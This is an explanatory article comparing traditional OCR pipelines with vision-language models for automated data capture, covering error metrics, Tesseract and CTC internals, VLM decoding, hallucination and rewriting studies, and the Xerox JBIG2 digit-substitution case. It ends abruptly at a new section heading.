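# Document AI and the decline of traditional OCR: how vision-language models change the reliability of automated data capture

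## What automated data capture is and how the reading step has changed

Automated data capture is the use of software to turn documents (paper forms, scans, PDFs) into database records. Companies use it on invoices, bank statements and tax forms, and libraries use it to make old newspapers searchable. Every such system has to read the words in an image of a page. For decades the usual method was optical character recognition (OCR). Traditional OCR works in separate steps: it finds the text in the image, recognises the characters and returns them with their positions and confidence scores. Recent versions use neural networks.

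Since the early 2020s, vision-language models (VLMs) have become a common way to read documents. A VLM takes an image and a prompt and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some VLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, are general-purpose, and others specialise in OCR. VLMs often handle bad scans better than older OCR engines do, but they also make mistakes that those engines rarely made.

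### One invoice, from scan to accounting record

Suppose a supplier sends a paper invoice for 1,480 euros. A clerk scans it, producing an image that the computer stores as a grid of coloured dots. The reading step turns the dots into text, often with the position of each word on the page. An extraction step then picks out the few values needed for the accounts and labels each one as the supplier, invoice number, date or total due.

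Next, software can check whether the line items and tax add up to the total, or whether the supplier appears in the company's own list. Google Cloud's *Document AI release notes* record a preview feature from June 2026 that lets customers of its document-capture service write validation rules for extracted data. Other checks rely on a confidence score, a number that indicates how likely a value is to be right. Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) presents these scores as a way for an application to decide which values a person should review and which can be accepted without review. Accepting a value into the record without human review is called straight-through processing.

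In the last step, the accounting system stores the total. A careful design also stores a link to the place on the scan that supports it, which people in the field call grounding. The payment run then uses the stored number, and probably nobody opens the scan again.

Some products combine these steps. A VLM can go from the image to the named fields in one pass, which may leave no intermediate text to inspect when a total looks odd.

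The sequence includes both transcription, which copies everything on the page, and extraction, which returns chosen fields. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines OCR as transcription. The output should reconstruct all the visible text and structure and contain nothing that the image doesn't support. The survey classes field extraction as a separate downstream task.

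Reading errors affect transcription and data capture differently. In a transcribed newspaper page, one wrong letter among several thousand may make a search miss a word, and a human reader will hardly notice it, but a missing paragraph is much worse. When software captures data from an invoice, it can garble the whole footer without affecting the accounts, while one wrong digit in the total means paying the wrong sum. The stored total also has no surrounding sentence to make the wrong digit look strange.

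Extraction can also fail even when the text is read perfectly, for instance by returning the subtotal as the total. Some extracted values do not appear on the page. Since August 2025, Google Cloud's production extractor has supported "derived" fields, which let the model infer a value such as the country from an address. These fields are useful, but nobody can check an inferred value by looking for it on the scan.

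### Counting the errors

The standard measures for transcription are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both compare the output with a correct text that a person has prepared. COSMOS Lab, in a comparison of eight transcription methods, gives the usual formula:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the reader substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of characters in the correct text. WER is the same calculation using words instead of characters.

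The invoice line "Total due: 1,480.00 EUR" has 23 characters, counting spaces, and four words. If the output is "Total due: 1,430.00 EUR", there is one substitution, so the CER is 1/23, or about 4.3%, and the WER is 1/4, or 25%. If the output is instead "Total duc: 1,480.00 EUR", both rates are the same, but the company pays the right amount.

Extraction therefore needs its own measure, field accuracy, which is the share of extracted values that are exactly right under a stated matching rule. For the total, the first output scores zero and the second scores one. The rule must be set in advance and must specify, for example, whether "1480" matches "1,480.00".

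CER can exceed 100% because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator. COSMOS Lab gives the example of a model that hallucinates (produces plausible text that the image does not support) and scores 6.11, or 611%. One such page badly distorts an average. If 99 pages have a CER of 2% and the hundredth has 611%, the mean is about 8%.

### From reading machines to generated text

With the earliest reading machines, people still did most of the reading. Edmund Fournier d'Albe's optophone, from about 1914, turned printed shapes into musical tones that a blind listener learned to interpret. Gustav Tauschek's 1929 machine identified printed characters by comparing them with stored templates. Commercial use began in the 1950s. In 1954, *Reader's Digest* installed a machine that converted typewritten sales reports into punched cards.

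These machines read one typeface at a time, and for a while it was easier to change the print than the machine. The typefaces OCR-A and OCR-B, both from 1968, have letter shapes drawn for automatic reading. Omni-font OCR, which handles nearly any typeface, is usually credited to the company Ray Kurzweil founded in 1974, although the firm CompuScan and others were already using the idea. Tesseract, the free engine that many archives still run, became publicly available in 2005.

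Neural networks then replaced much of the hand-designed processing in OCR engines. CRNN, an influential 2015 design, recognised a strip of text as a sequence instead of first cutting it into separate letters. Tesseract later added a neural recogniser that works on whole lines. "Traditional" OCR therefore means a series of separate steps, each using the results of earlier ones, even if some of those steps use neural networks.

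To capture data from an invoice, a program has to recognise the characters and also work out which of the many numbers on the page is the total. Layout-aware extraction models such as LayoutLM addressed the second task. They take the words and coordinates from an OCR engine, together with visual features of the page, and learn how wording, position and appearance go together. However, they depend on the accuracy of the OCR text. If the OCR engine misreads the total as 1,430.00, a layout-aware model can correctly label that number as the total and still deliver the wrong amount.

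Li and colleagues cite the way errors are passed on, along with the cost of running a separate OCR stage, as a reason to build models that go directly from image to output. Donut (2021) generated structured results for document tasks without an OCR engine. Nougat (2023) adapted Donut's design to transcribe whole pages of scientific papers, including formulas and tables. Later systems connected the image-processing component to a large language model already trained on a large amount of text.

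By 2026 there were many of these. *The olmOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) presents olmOCR as a fully open system. Its VLM has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while PaddlePaddle's *PaddleOCR-VL-1.8* has 1 billion. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro will also transcribe a page if prompted.

Older and newer designs now coexist. PaddleOCR, the toolkit behind that last specialised VLM, also gained a new conventional engine in June 2026, PP-OCRv6, whose largest version has about 35 million parameters. Li and colleagues sort current systems into five families: traditional modular toolkits, VLMs specialised for documents, hybrids in which a layout step cuts up the page and a VLM reads the pieces, general-purpose VLMs, and commercial services that often disclose too little for outsiders to tell which design they use.

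### Whether traditional OCR is in decline

Commercial products offer good evidence that traditional OCR is declining in data extraction. Google Cloud moved its custom document classifier from classical machine learning to the generative model Gemini 2.5 Flash in September 2025, and in early 2026 it previewed a layout parser and an extractor that run on Gemini 3. Another extractor, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, followed in July. Automation Anywhere's *Document Automation v.39 リリース* lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as pre-installed models for data extraction. According to its *Document Intelligence release notes* (2026), ServiceNow still supports its older capture application but now hides it on new installations and steers customers to a successor under its Now Assist brand.

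Retirement notices are imperfect evidence that vendors are abandoning the old technology. Google set 30 June 2026 as the end date for a long list of older processors, including ones for passports, W-9 tax forms and utility bills. But the list also includes an early version of the new technology, a foundation model from August 2023.

The reading step inside these products has changed less than the extraction step. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding is now generally available* (2025) recommends the service as the starting point for new document work and says that specialised models handle OCR and layout while generative AI extracts the fields. Microsoft's technical documentation also describes OCR as the way text is read from the page. Even in extraction, Microsoft reports that some tasks in its newest tax-form analyzers use no language-model tokens. Google still offers a separate OCR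 processor and made a new version generally available in February 2025. UiPath's *Document Understanding release notes* (2026) list a February fix to extraction models "such as LayoutLM", which suggests that customers still depend on them.

A pipeline may also use a language model to read the page. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) reports that pipeline designs remain widely adopted. It describes versions in which one language-model-based recogniser replaces several older ones, and another in which a single language model finds the regions of the page and then reads them. In Li and colleagues' classification, Mistral OCR 4 provides a single document model, while the Google and Azure services provide separate processors, much as a traditional toolkit does.

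Public archives give firmer evidence because they describe the software they ran. *OCR at the Internet Archive with Tesseract and hOCR* (Wajer, 2020, last updated February 2023) reports that the Internet Archive finished moving from proprietary software to Tesseract near the end of 2020. The archive stores a position and a confidence value for every word. The Library of Congress also chose Tesseract to replace the poor early text in its newspaper collection. *Improving Machine-Readable Text for Newspapers in Chronicling America* (Yarasavage, 2025) reports that the library had reprocessed over 170,000 of more than 23 million pages. That is under 1% of the collection, so the library's choice of Tesseract for new work is little evidence of how most of its text was produced.

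*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative case, a joint project of Boston Public Library and Harvard to process 1.47 million newspaper scans from 1795 to 1930. In early tests, traditional engines often failed to find the columns and had trouble with large decorative type. VLMs did better on whole pages, but their results were inconsistent and much worse on dense pages. So the team trained a small detection model to cut each scan into pieces, about 56 per page, and ran both Tesseract 5 and dots.mocr, a specialised VLM with 3 billion parameters, on all 83.1 million pieces. The team estimated that using leading commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000.

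Cargnelutti and colleagues kept Tesseract because its failures are well understood, it rarely invents a whole word or sentence, and it gives the position of each word, which library search systems need. The VLM produced more text, 16.3 billion tokens against 14.7 billion, and they link the difference to its ability to recover dense, decorative or damaged passages. That is probably part of the explanation, but a token count cannot separate recovered text from invented text, and they acknowledge that dots.mocr sometimes hallucinates or repeats the same token endlessly.

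These page counts measure adoption directly, because they record how many pages an institution put through a named engine. Vendors' announcements mostly lack such figures. In Microsoft's announcement, a KPMG executive speaks of transforming audit for 95,000 professionals, which is the size of a workforce, not the number of documents the software has read. Microsoft's percentages for improved accuracy come from its internal evaluations. Release notes are good evidence of what a company sells and when, but they do not count the pages customers send to each version. None of these sources gives traditional OCR's market share or the rate at which it is falling.

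"Decline" is fair if it means that capture systems are relying less on traditional OCR alone, especially for extracting fields. OCR is still widely used as a component, sometimes on the same page as a VLM. Someone running a capture system may well be using both without knowing which produced a given value.

Traditional OCR can leave obvious errors where text is damaged, while a vision-language model (VLM) can fill the gap with plausible words. Cargnelutti and colleagues show this with a damaged advertisement from one of their scans. Tesseract's output includes the visibly wrong "Ste age Revs s may he found", while an earlier version of their VLM returned "Storage-Rooms may be found on application at The Advertiser Office", supplying letters that the damage had removed. The team calls this a helpful hallucination and warns that the same mechanism can produce errors. In a Boston Public Library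 example, a funeral notice from 1910, the old text has "Mrs. Clifford a eyo" and the new text has "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". The new version is far more useful to a genealogist, but its neatness is no evidence that the surname is right, and in a damaged invoice total there is no grammar to help with a missing digit.

Average scores can also hide serious errors on individual documents. In a test on 359 scans from the early twentieth century, *Optical Character Recognition for Pre-Digital Historical Documents using Large Language Models* found that a general-purpose model from Mistral had better results overall but made serious errors on two documents, while olmOCR scored almost as well and was more consistent. Published tests may also differ greatly from the documents at hand. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) found that evaluation still centres on modern,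 Western and institutional material, even as systems rely more on VLMs. For anyone responsible for the records, the practical question is how changing the reader affects the number, kind and visibility of errors.

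## How a traditional OCR pipeline reads a page and where it errs

A traditional OCR engine cleans up the image, works out the layout, finds the lines of text, recognises the characters and compares the result with stored information about the language. An early mistake usually reaches the final text. Tesseract is a good engine to study because its original developer, Ray Smith, has published detailed accounts of how it works.

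### Cleaning up the image

Most engines begin with binarisation, which turns the scan into pure black and white. A greyscale scan stores each dot as a brightness, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the simplest rule treats everything darker than the midpoint as ink. A faint stroke with a brightness of 150 then disappears, and a coffee stain at 110 becomes ink. Adaptive methods choose a different cut-off for each part of the page. The OCR vendor ABBYY warns in *How Adaptive Binarization and background filtering is working in OCR technologies* that a very simple method leaves too many stray dots around characters on a textured background, which makes recognition worse.

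Bad binarisation breaks or joins characters. An "h" falls into two pieces if the cut-off removes too much, and an "r" fuses with the "m" beside it if the cut-off keeps too much. A decimal point is only a few dots wide, so clean-up can delete it along with the dirt.

More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. Smith, in *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine*, describes a method that fits a statistical model to the brightness of ink and paper. It works well on artificial images generated from the same model but fails on many real ones, because in thin print the grey pixels at the edges of letters far outnumber the fully dark ones. It can do worse than a fixed cut-off at the midpoint.

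Scan quality also matters a lot. *Using Tesseract*, a user's guide, warns that recognition is "surprisingly sensitive" to resolution and sharpness, and that even barely visible defects can affect it. Gupta, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Stage Framework to Boost Optical Character Recognition Performance on LowQuality Document Images* that Tesseract does very badly on low-resolution pages, coloured text, tables and charts.

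### Finding the columns and lines

Layout analysis divides the page into columns, tables and pictures and puts the text in order. Tesseract at first had no such step because Hewlett-Packard, where Smith developed it, already had separate layout software. Its developers later added one that can handle several columns.

If the engine misses the gap between two columns, it reads straight across both. On an invoice with the supplier's address beside the customer's, the output may put half of each company's name on one line, even if the engine recognizes every word correctly. Smith suggests calculating the word error rate twice, once counting word order and once ignoring it. The difference gives a rough estimate of how much error the layout step introduced.

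Within each block, the engine has to find the lines of text. Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* describes how Tesseract does this. Tesseract groups touching black dots into blobs, most of which are single characters. It sets aside very small blobs, which are probably punctuation, accents or dirt, and very tall ones, such as decorative capitals. Then it works across the page, assigning the remaining blobs to lines and tracking the slope, and finally puts the ones it set aside back where they seem to belong. The lines may curve, as they do near the spine of a scanned book.

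The pipeline can lose a line of text if the layout step classifies it as part of a picture, or if the line-detection step treats small print as dirt. The recogniser never receives that part of the image, and the output has no gap where the line was.

Spaces between words cause errors too. In one of Smith's examples, "11.9%", the gap between the two 1s is about as wide as an ordinary space. Tesseract measures gaps only between the baseline and the top of a lowercase x, and decides unclear cases after it has recognised the word. If it still reads the gap as a space, the output is "1 1.9%", and an extraction step that takes the second piece will record 1.9%.

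Smith's test results suggest how much these early steps matter. On 271 million characters of English, Tesseract substituted 0.47% of the characters but got 6.4% of the words wrong. At about six characters per word, the substitutions could have caused errors in at most about 2.9% of the words. Much of the rest comes from spacing and layout mistakes, which only the word figure includes, and some comes from spacing errors in the reference texts.

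### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Merged columns may have produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which appears in about two dozen scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reported this explanation, which the software engineer Alexander Magazinov had suggested. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" stands in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that ignored the gap would have joined them. Magazinov speculated that an AI model then learned the phrase and reproduced it in machine-written text, which other papers plagiarised.

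Most of the papers had authors from Iran, and readers soon offered a simpler explanation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch's *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025) covered this possibility later the same month.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, concluded that a digitisation error and a translation error had independently produced the same nonsense phrase. They found merged columns in the digitised text of two papers from the 1950s, and attributed the phrase in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 to translation. When they gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. They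 think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

The column merge is well supported, because Snoswell and colleagues show the printed columns and the 1959 article comes up in a web search for the phrase. Its role in the later papers is much less certain. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't explain papers from 2017 and 2019. The Farsi explanation fits those dates and accounts for the authors' nationality. Language models may have helped spread the phrase when it became more common in the 2020s, but the tests with GPT-3 show only that the model had learned it, not how any particular author came to use it.

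### Recognising characters by shape

Tesseract's original recogniser works on one character at a time. It cuts the character's outline into 50 to 100 short pieces and compares the position and direction of each with those of stored characters. It also compares each stored character with the image, because almost every piece of a "c" fits an "e" and a one-way comparison would score the two about equally. The second comparison shows that the crossbar of the "e" is missing from the image.

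When a word matches poorly, the engine cuts its worst-scoring shape at a notch in the outline, in case two letters are touching. If cutting doesn't help, it tries joining fragments. It stops as soon as the word matches well enough, which lowers the risk of cutting a good character into "iii" but sometimes leaves the word wrongly divided.

The engine also adapts to the typeface. It uses letters from words it has recognised confidently as examples for the rest of the page, starting after only three samples of a letter. Smith reports that this typically cuts errors by 30% to 60% on a large enough document. But a word the engine has confidently misread can supply bad examples. Lee and Smith describe this difficulty in work on adapting an engine to whole books, where the system has to identify which of its answers are reliable enough to learn from.

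OCR can't tell some characters apart by shape alone. A capital "I" and a small "l" look alike in Arial, "1" and "l" look alike in Times Roman, and in many typefaces a zero resembles a capital "O". Some Cyrillic letters look exactly like Latin ones. In an ordinary word, the neighbouring letters are usually enough to identify the character, but in an invoice number such as "IO-10l7" they aren't.

### Reading a whole line with CTC

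Many neural engines that read a whole line at once, including CRNN and Tesseract's newer recogniser, use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which turns a long sequence of predictions into a shorter string of characters.

The software slices the line image into narrow vertical strips called frames. *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan, 2018) describes an experimental network in which each frame was 30 pixels high and two wide. For every frame, the network gives a probability for each character in a fixed alphabet and for one extra symbol, the blank, and these probabilities add up to one. A blank means that no new character starts in that frame. It is different from a printed space, which has its own place in the alphabet.

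The simplest way to get text is to take the most probable symbol in each frame, merge neighbouring repeats into one, and then delete the blanks. Suppose the printed amount is 100 and covers nine frames. A dash stands for the blank:

| Step | Correct reading | Blank between the zeros missed |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable symbol in each frame | 1 1 – 0 0 – 0 0 – | 1 1 – 0 0 0 0 0 – |
| After merging repeats | 1 – 0 – 0 – | 1 – 0 – |
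| After deleting blanks | 100 | 10 |

The blank lets the method distinguish one wide zero from two adjacent zeros. If the zeros are so close together that the network outputs no blank between them, the transcribed amount loses a digit.

Several sequences of symbols can collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

P(text | image) = Σ p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × p_T(s_T)

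Here T is the number of frames, p₁(s₁) is the probability of symbol s₁ in the first frame, and the sum covers every sequence that collapses to the text. For example, suppose a smudged digit covers two frames. In the first frame, the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "6", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to the blank. In the second, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in the same order. Three sequences collapse to "6": two sixes (0.10), a six and a blank (0.25), and a blank and a six (0.04). Their sum is 0.39, compared with 0.30 for "8". The engine writes "6", and the plain text does not show that "8" was a close alternative.

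Training raises the total probability of the correct text. A large part of CTC's appeal is that nobody has to mark which frames in the training images belong to which character.

CTC limits the output in two ways. First, each character needs at least one frame, so the text can't have more characters than the line has frames. Sabir and colleagues built a network with 700 frames per line, which could return at most 700 characters. This limit is loose, since five characters in their widest typeface took up about 88 frames, and the network could still insert a few extra letters. But it can't keep producing text after the line has ended, and a frame of empty paper should give a blank. Second, the alphabet is fixed. If it has no euro sign, the engine has to return some other symbol or nothing.

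These limits don't apply to every specialised recogniser. Microsoft's TrOCR, for example, generates its text token by token.

### Dictionaries and learned expectations

People sometimes describe traditional OCR as reading only the shapes on the page, with no expectations about language. That is too simple. Tesseract's older recogniser proposes several candidates for each word, including the best dictionary word, the best number and the string that fits the shapes best. It gives each candidate a rating:

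r = Σ lᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between character i and its stored shape, and lᵢ is the length of the character's outline. The engine multiplies each rating by a weight for the type of candidate and picks the lowest result. Suppose an invoice comes from a Ms Hause. "Hause" fits the shapes best, with a rating of 10.0, and "House" gets 10.8. If the weight is 1.2 for strings outside the dictionary and 1.0 for dictionary words, the results are 12.0 and 10.8, and the engine writes "House". (The numbers are invented.)

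OCR developers have been wary of strong language models because of wrong corrections like this one. Smith argues in *Limits on the Application of Frequency-based Language Models to OCR* that when recognition is already very accurate, a model based on word frequency can do more harm than good unless developers apply it carefully. If the shapes give the right word 99 times in 100, most of the words a correction could change are already right. Lee and Smith add that a language model often rejects the words most specific to a book's topic because they are rare in general text. On poor scans, however, giving the language model more weight can help a lot.

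Operators have some control over this. According to *Using Tesseract*, the engine's language files include data on common words, while its script files cover only the shapes of characters, and users can add a local word list. A script file may work better for a batch of part numbers and is worth testing.

Even without a dictionary, a recogniser can learn a language prior from its training text, meaning a bias towards likely character sequences that doesn't depend on the image. Sabir and colleagues measured this prior in a recurrent network, which carries information along the line from frame to frame. They trained the network on images of sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*, then tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, both as written and with the characters shuffled. The shuffled sentences contained the same characters in the same typefaces, so any difference in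 accuracy had to come from context.

| Typeface | CER, normal sentences | CER, shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Arial Narrow | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Times | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Comic Bold | 2.4% | 2.6% |

In further tests on short strings, the network used up to about five characters of context. In the Times font, it misread "l" 20.6% of the time in familiar two-letter strings, mostly as "I", but only 0.5% of the time in familiar five-letter strings. But it misread "e" as "c" about 72% of the time however long the string was.

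For data capture, the results on unfamiliar strings are more worrying. The network read "j" in Arial Narrow perfectly in five-letter strings common in its training text, but misread it about 29% of the time in strings with no familiar letter pairs. Reference codes are often strings like these. The images were clean and computer-generated and the network was small, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a commercial engine. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a recogniser can depend on language patterns even without a dictionary.

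### The output record and errors that look normal

Here is what an engine might return for the line "Total due: 1,480.00 EUR" after misreading one digit. Each word has a score and a box, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the scan:

| Text | Left | Top | Width | Height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1210 | 2304 | 96 | 31 | 96 |
| due: | 1318 | 2304 | 78 | 31 | 95 |
| 1,430.00 | 1422 | 2304 | 148 | 34 | 91 |
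| EUR | 1584 | 2304 | 70 | 31 | 94 |

The box lets a reviewer find the 8 on the scan, but the score is harder to interpret. In the older Tesseract design, the value called confidence is based on the distance from a stored shape, and Smith says it isn't a probability. A score of 91 therefore doesn't mean a 91% chance of being right, and only testing can show how well an engine's scores predict its errors.

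This record also shows that traditional OCR makes silent errors, which are wrong outputs with no visible sign of being wrong, as well as visible ones. The amount 1,430.00 is a plausible number, and with a score of 91 it may go straight into the accounts. Reading "Hause" as "House" is also a silent error, and so is missing a line.

### When the scan itself is wrong

A digit can also change before OCR starts. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and found that some room sizes had changed. One room was labelled 14 square metres although it was clearly larger than its neighbour, which was labelled 22. His report, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also describes a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. The false digits were sharp and well formed, and someone noticed the 85 only because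 the costs should have been in ascending order.

Kriesel had switched OCR off, and the cause was image compression. To save space, the scanner divided the page into small pieces, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one picture for each group. When it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, it printed the stored 8 in both places. The files used JBIG2, a standard image format that also has a lossless mode that keeps the differences between each piece and the stored picture. Kriesel therefore blames how Xerox's software used the format, not the format itself.

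Xerox first replied that the problem would not occur at the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it with the recommended "higher" quality setting at 300 dots per inch. On 12 August Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could change digits in all three compression modes. Ten days later it began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

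The evidence for this case is much stronger than for "vegetative electron microscopy". Kriesel published test pages, people around the world reproduced the fault, and the manufacturer confirmed it. Any reader, even a perfect one, would have copied the wrong digit from such a scan, and a reviewer who compared the value with the stored image would have seen a match. Finding the error would have required the paper original or a check such as adding up the line items.

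## How a vision-language model reads a page and why it can write what is not there

A VLM turns the page image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them to a language model, which writes the text without separate steps for finding lines or recognising characters. The language model first learned to continue text plausibly. This helps the VLM cope with bad scans, but also explains why it sometimes writes words that are not on the page.

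### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language decoder. Alibaba's Qwen models are a typical example.

The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, which are 14 pixels wide in Qwen2.5-VL (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). It turns each patch into a vector and adjusts that vector using information from other patches. The vector for a vertical stroke can therefore differ if the next patch contains a crossbar.

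The connector is a small network that merges neighbouring vectors and converts them to the format the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token. The decoder is a large language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the patch vectors enter the decoder's context like the vectors of any other token, so it processes image and text as one sequence.

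An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Dividing it into 14-pixel patches produces about 44,000 patches, which merge into about 11,000 visual tokens. Processing that many tokens takes a lot of computation, so many systems shrink the page first, which degrades small print the most. Li and colleagues note that earlier encoders worked at only 224 to 384 pixels and could miss small characters or fine table lines.

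### The formula for generating text

The decoder calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the output, and repeats the calculation with that token included. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

P(y | V, T) = P(y₁ | V, T) × P(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | V, T, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

V stands for the visual tokens, T for the prompt, and y₁ to yₙ for the output tokens, the last of which is a special end marker. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the same product for text alone. In a VLM, each probability is also conditioned on the image.

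On the invoice line "Total due: 1,480.00 EUR", the probability that the model assigns to the 8 depends on the image, the instruction to transcribe, and everything the model has already written, including the line items. A wrong token also becomes part of the context for later ones. At each step, the software can take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, two runs on the same scan may give different text.

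Unlike CTC, this formula neither ties each prediction to a strip of the image nor limits the length of the text.

### Position, length and stopping

The formula doesn't specify which part of the page a token comes from, so the model has to learn where to find the evidence. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works inside the decoder, which contains hundreds of units called attention heads. Each head assigns weights to positions in the sequence and passes on information mainly from those with high weights. In three OCR models, the researchers found a small set of heads whose highest weight often fell on the patches showing the text being written.

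When Huangfu and colleagues switched off the OCR heads for tables in GLM-OCR, a table-accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.90, compared with 0.03 when they switched off the same number of other heads. In a general-purpose Qwen model, 13 to 17 of the top 20 OCR heads, depending on the task, were also among the top 20 for copying words from a text prompt. They therefore describe OCR in a VLM as repeated copying and pasting from the image.

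The model therefore has a link to the page while it generates text, but ordinary output doesn't preserve it. Li and colleagues point out that plain Markdown, HTML or LaTeX generally doesn't record which image region the text came from. Some models can also write coordinates, but they generate these as tokens, as they do words, so the coordinates can also be wrong.

The output also has no fixed length. Generation ends when the model produces the end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. If the end marker comes too early, the rest of the page is missing, and the text before it may look normal.

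If the model doesn't produce the end marker, it may get stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same text until something stops it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that this often happened at long rows of dots, which are also common in price lists and tables of contents. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes how each repetition makes the next one more probable.

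An empty page is another difficult case, because the model has to produce the end marker almost immediately. Li and colleagues report that a software bug kept blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR 2, and the model then invented text on blank pages. Fixing the bug and retraining did not change the model's benchmark scores, so the benchmark had not detected the problem.

### A smudged character, with invented numbers

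A simplified calculation shows how the image and the context can pull in different directions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose there is a smudge on the last letter of "due" in "Total due". Judging by shape alone, the image favours "c" over "e" by 3 to 1. But after "Total du", the context favours "e" over "c" by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, multiplies the two:

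odds of "e" against "c" = 1/3 × 20 = 20/3, or about 6.7 to 1

This is a probability of 20/23, or 87%. The model writes "due", which is right.

The same invoice lists the serial numbers of four pumps. The first three are 4481, 4482 and 4483, but the fourth pump comes from an older batch and its number is 4434, with a smudge on the 3. The image still favours 3 over 8 by 3 to 1, but the numbers the model has already written favour 8 by 20 to 1.

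| Printed text | Image | Context | Combined odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| due | "c" over "e", 3 to 1 | "e" over "c", 20 to 1 | "e", 6.7 to 1 | due (right) |
| 4434 | 3 over 8, 3 to 1 | 8 over 3, 20 to 1 | 8, 6.7 to 1 | 4484 (wrong) |

The model assigned the same 87% probability to the wrong serial number as to the right word, which is a reason to be cautious about using token probabilities to warn of errors.

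The arithmetic is sound. If "e" is the right letter in 20 out of 21 such cases, a reader that uses the context will make fewer mistakes than one that ignores it. But these odds come from ordinary words and regular sequences, and the fourth serial number doesn't follow the pattern. With neutral context, the model would have given the correct 3 a probability of 75%. A clearer image that favoured the 3 by 100 to 1 would also have been enough, since the combined odds would then be 5 to 1 for the 3.

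### How well the arithmetic fits real models

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, varied both the image and the context. They generated 781 pictures in which a misspelled word appears in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. All 15 VLMs they tested sometimes wrote the normal word, at rates from 8% to 59% on clear images. They call this replacement of legible text with a more plausible form "rewriting".

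Blurring the word made every model rewrite more often. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 19% to 40%. Removing context had the opposite effect: when the team greyed out everything around the word, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30% to 11%. Rewriting was also more common where a separate small language model had a stronger preference for the normal spelling. All of this fits the arithmetic. However, the team designed the pictures to create a conflict, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary documents. Nor is rewriting inevitable, since Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none of the scrambled English words in tests by Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*

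The arithmetic also predicts that errors will occur mainly where characters are unclear, but this prediction fits the evidence less well. For *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) assembled false equations from real handwriting, such as 37 × 9 = 533, where the correct answer is 333. Ten open VLMs changed the wrong digit to the arithmetically correct one in 1% to 10% of readings. Such changes can also happen by chance, but in a further test on new equations, nine of the ten models made them at least twice as often as their usual confusions between digits would predict.

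Many of the digits were legible. About half of the corrections in that further test involved digits that the same model had read correctly three times out of three when the researchers removed the operator and equals sign. In another test, they asked for one digit and the whole equation in the same reply. Some models gave the digit as written but put a different one in the equation, in up to 13.7% of replies. The models evidently had the correct visual information, but something overrode it as they wrote the equation.

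Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that models correct false equations partly because the decoder attends to the numbers being multiplied, added or subtracted. When they blocked that attention on images designed to provoke the error, Gemma-4-12B's corrections fell from 20.7% to 2.7% of readings. But no model corrected more than 0.7% of the false equations when given them as typed text. Perhaps even a legible image gives the decoder weaker evidence than typed characters do.

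Recent commercial models also have this problem. GPT-6 Luna made 31 corrections, compared with the 4 expected from its ordinary confusions, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with an expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few digits for a firm result. Four handwriting recognisers without large-scale language training made only 3 such corrections in 1,600 readings.

This is a particular worry for invoices. If a supplier has added up the line items wrongly and a VLM writes the correct sum instead of the total on the page, the misreading will pass a check that adds up the items. The experiment used single handwritten equations, so it doesn't show how often this happens on invoices.

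### Where in the network the error arises

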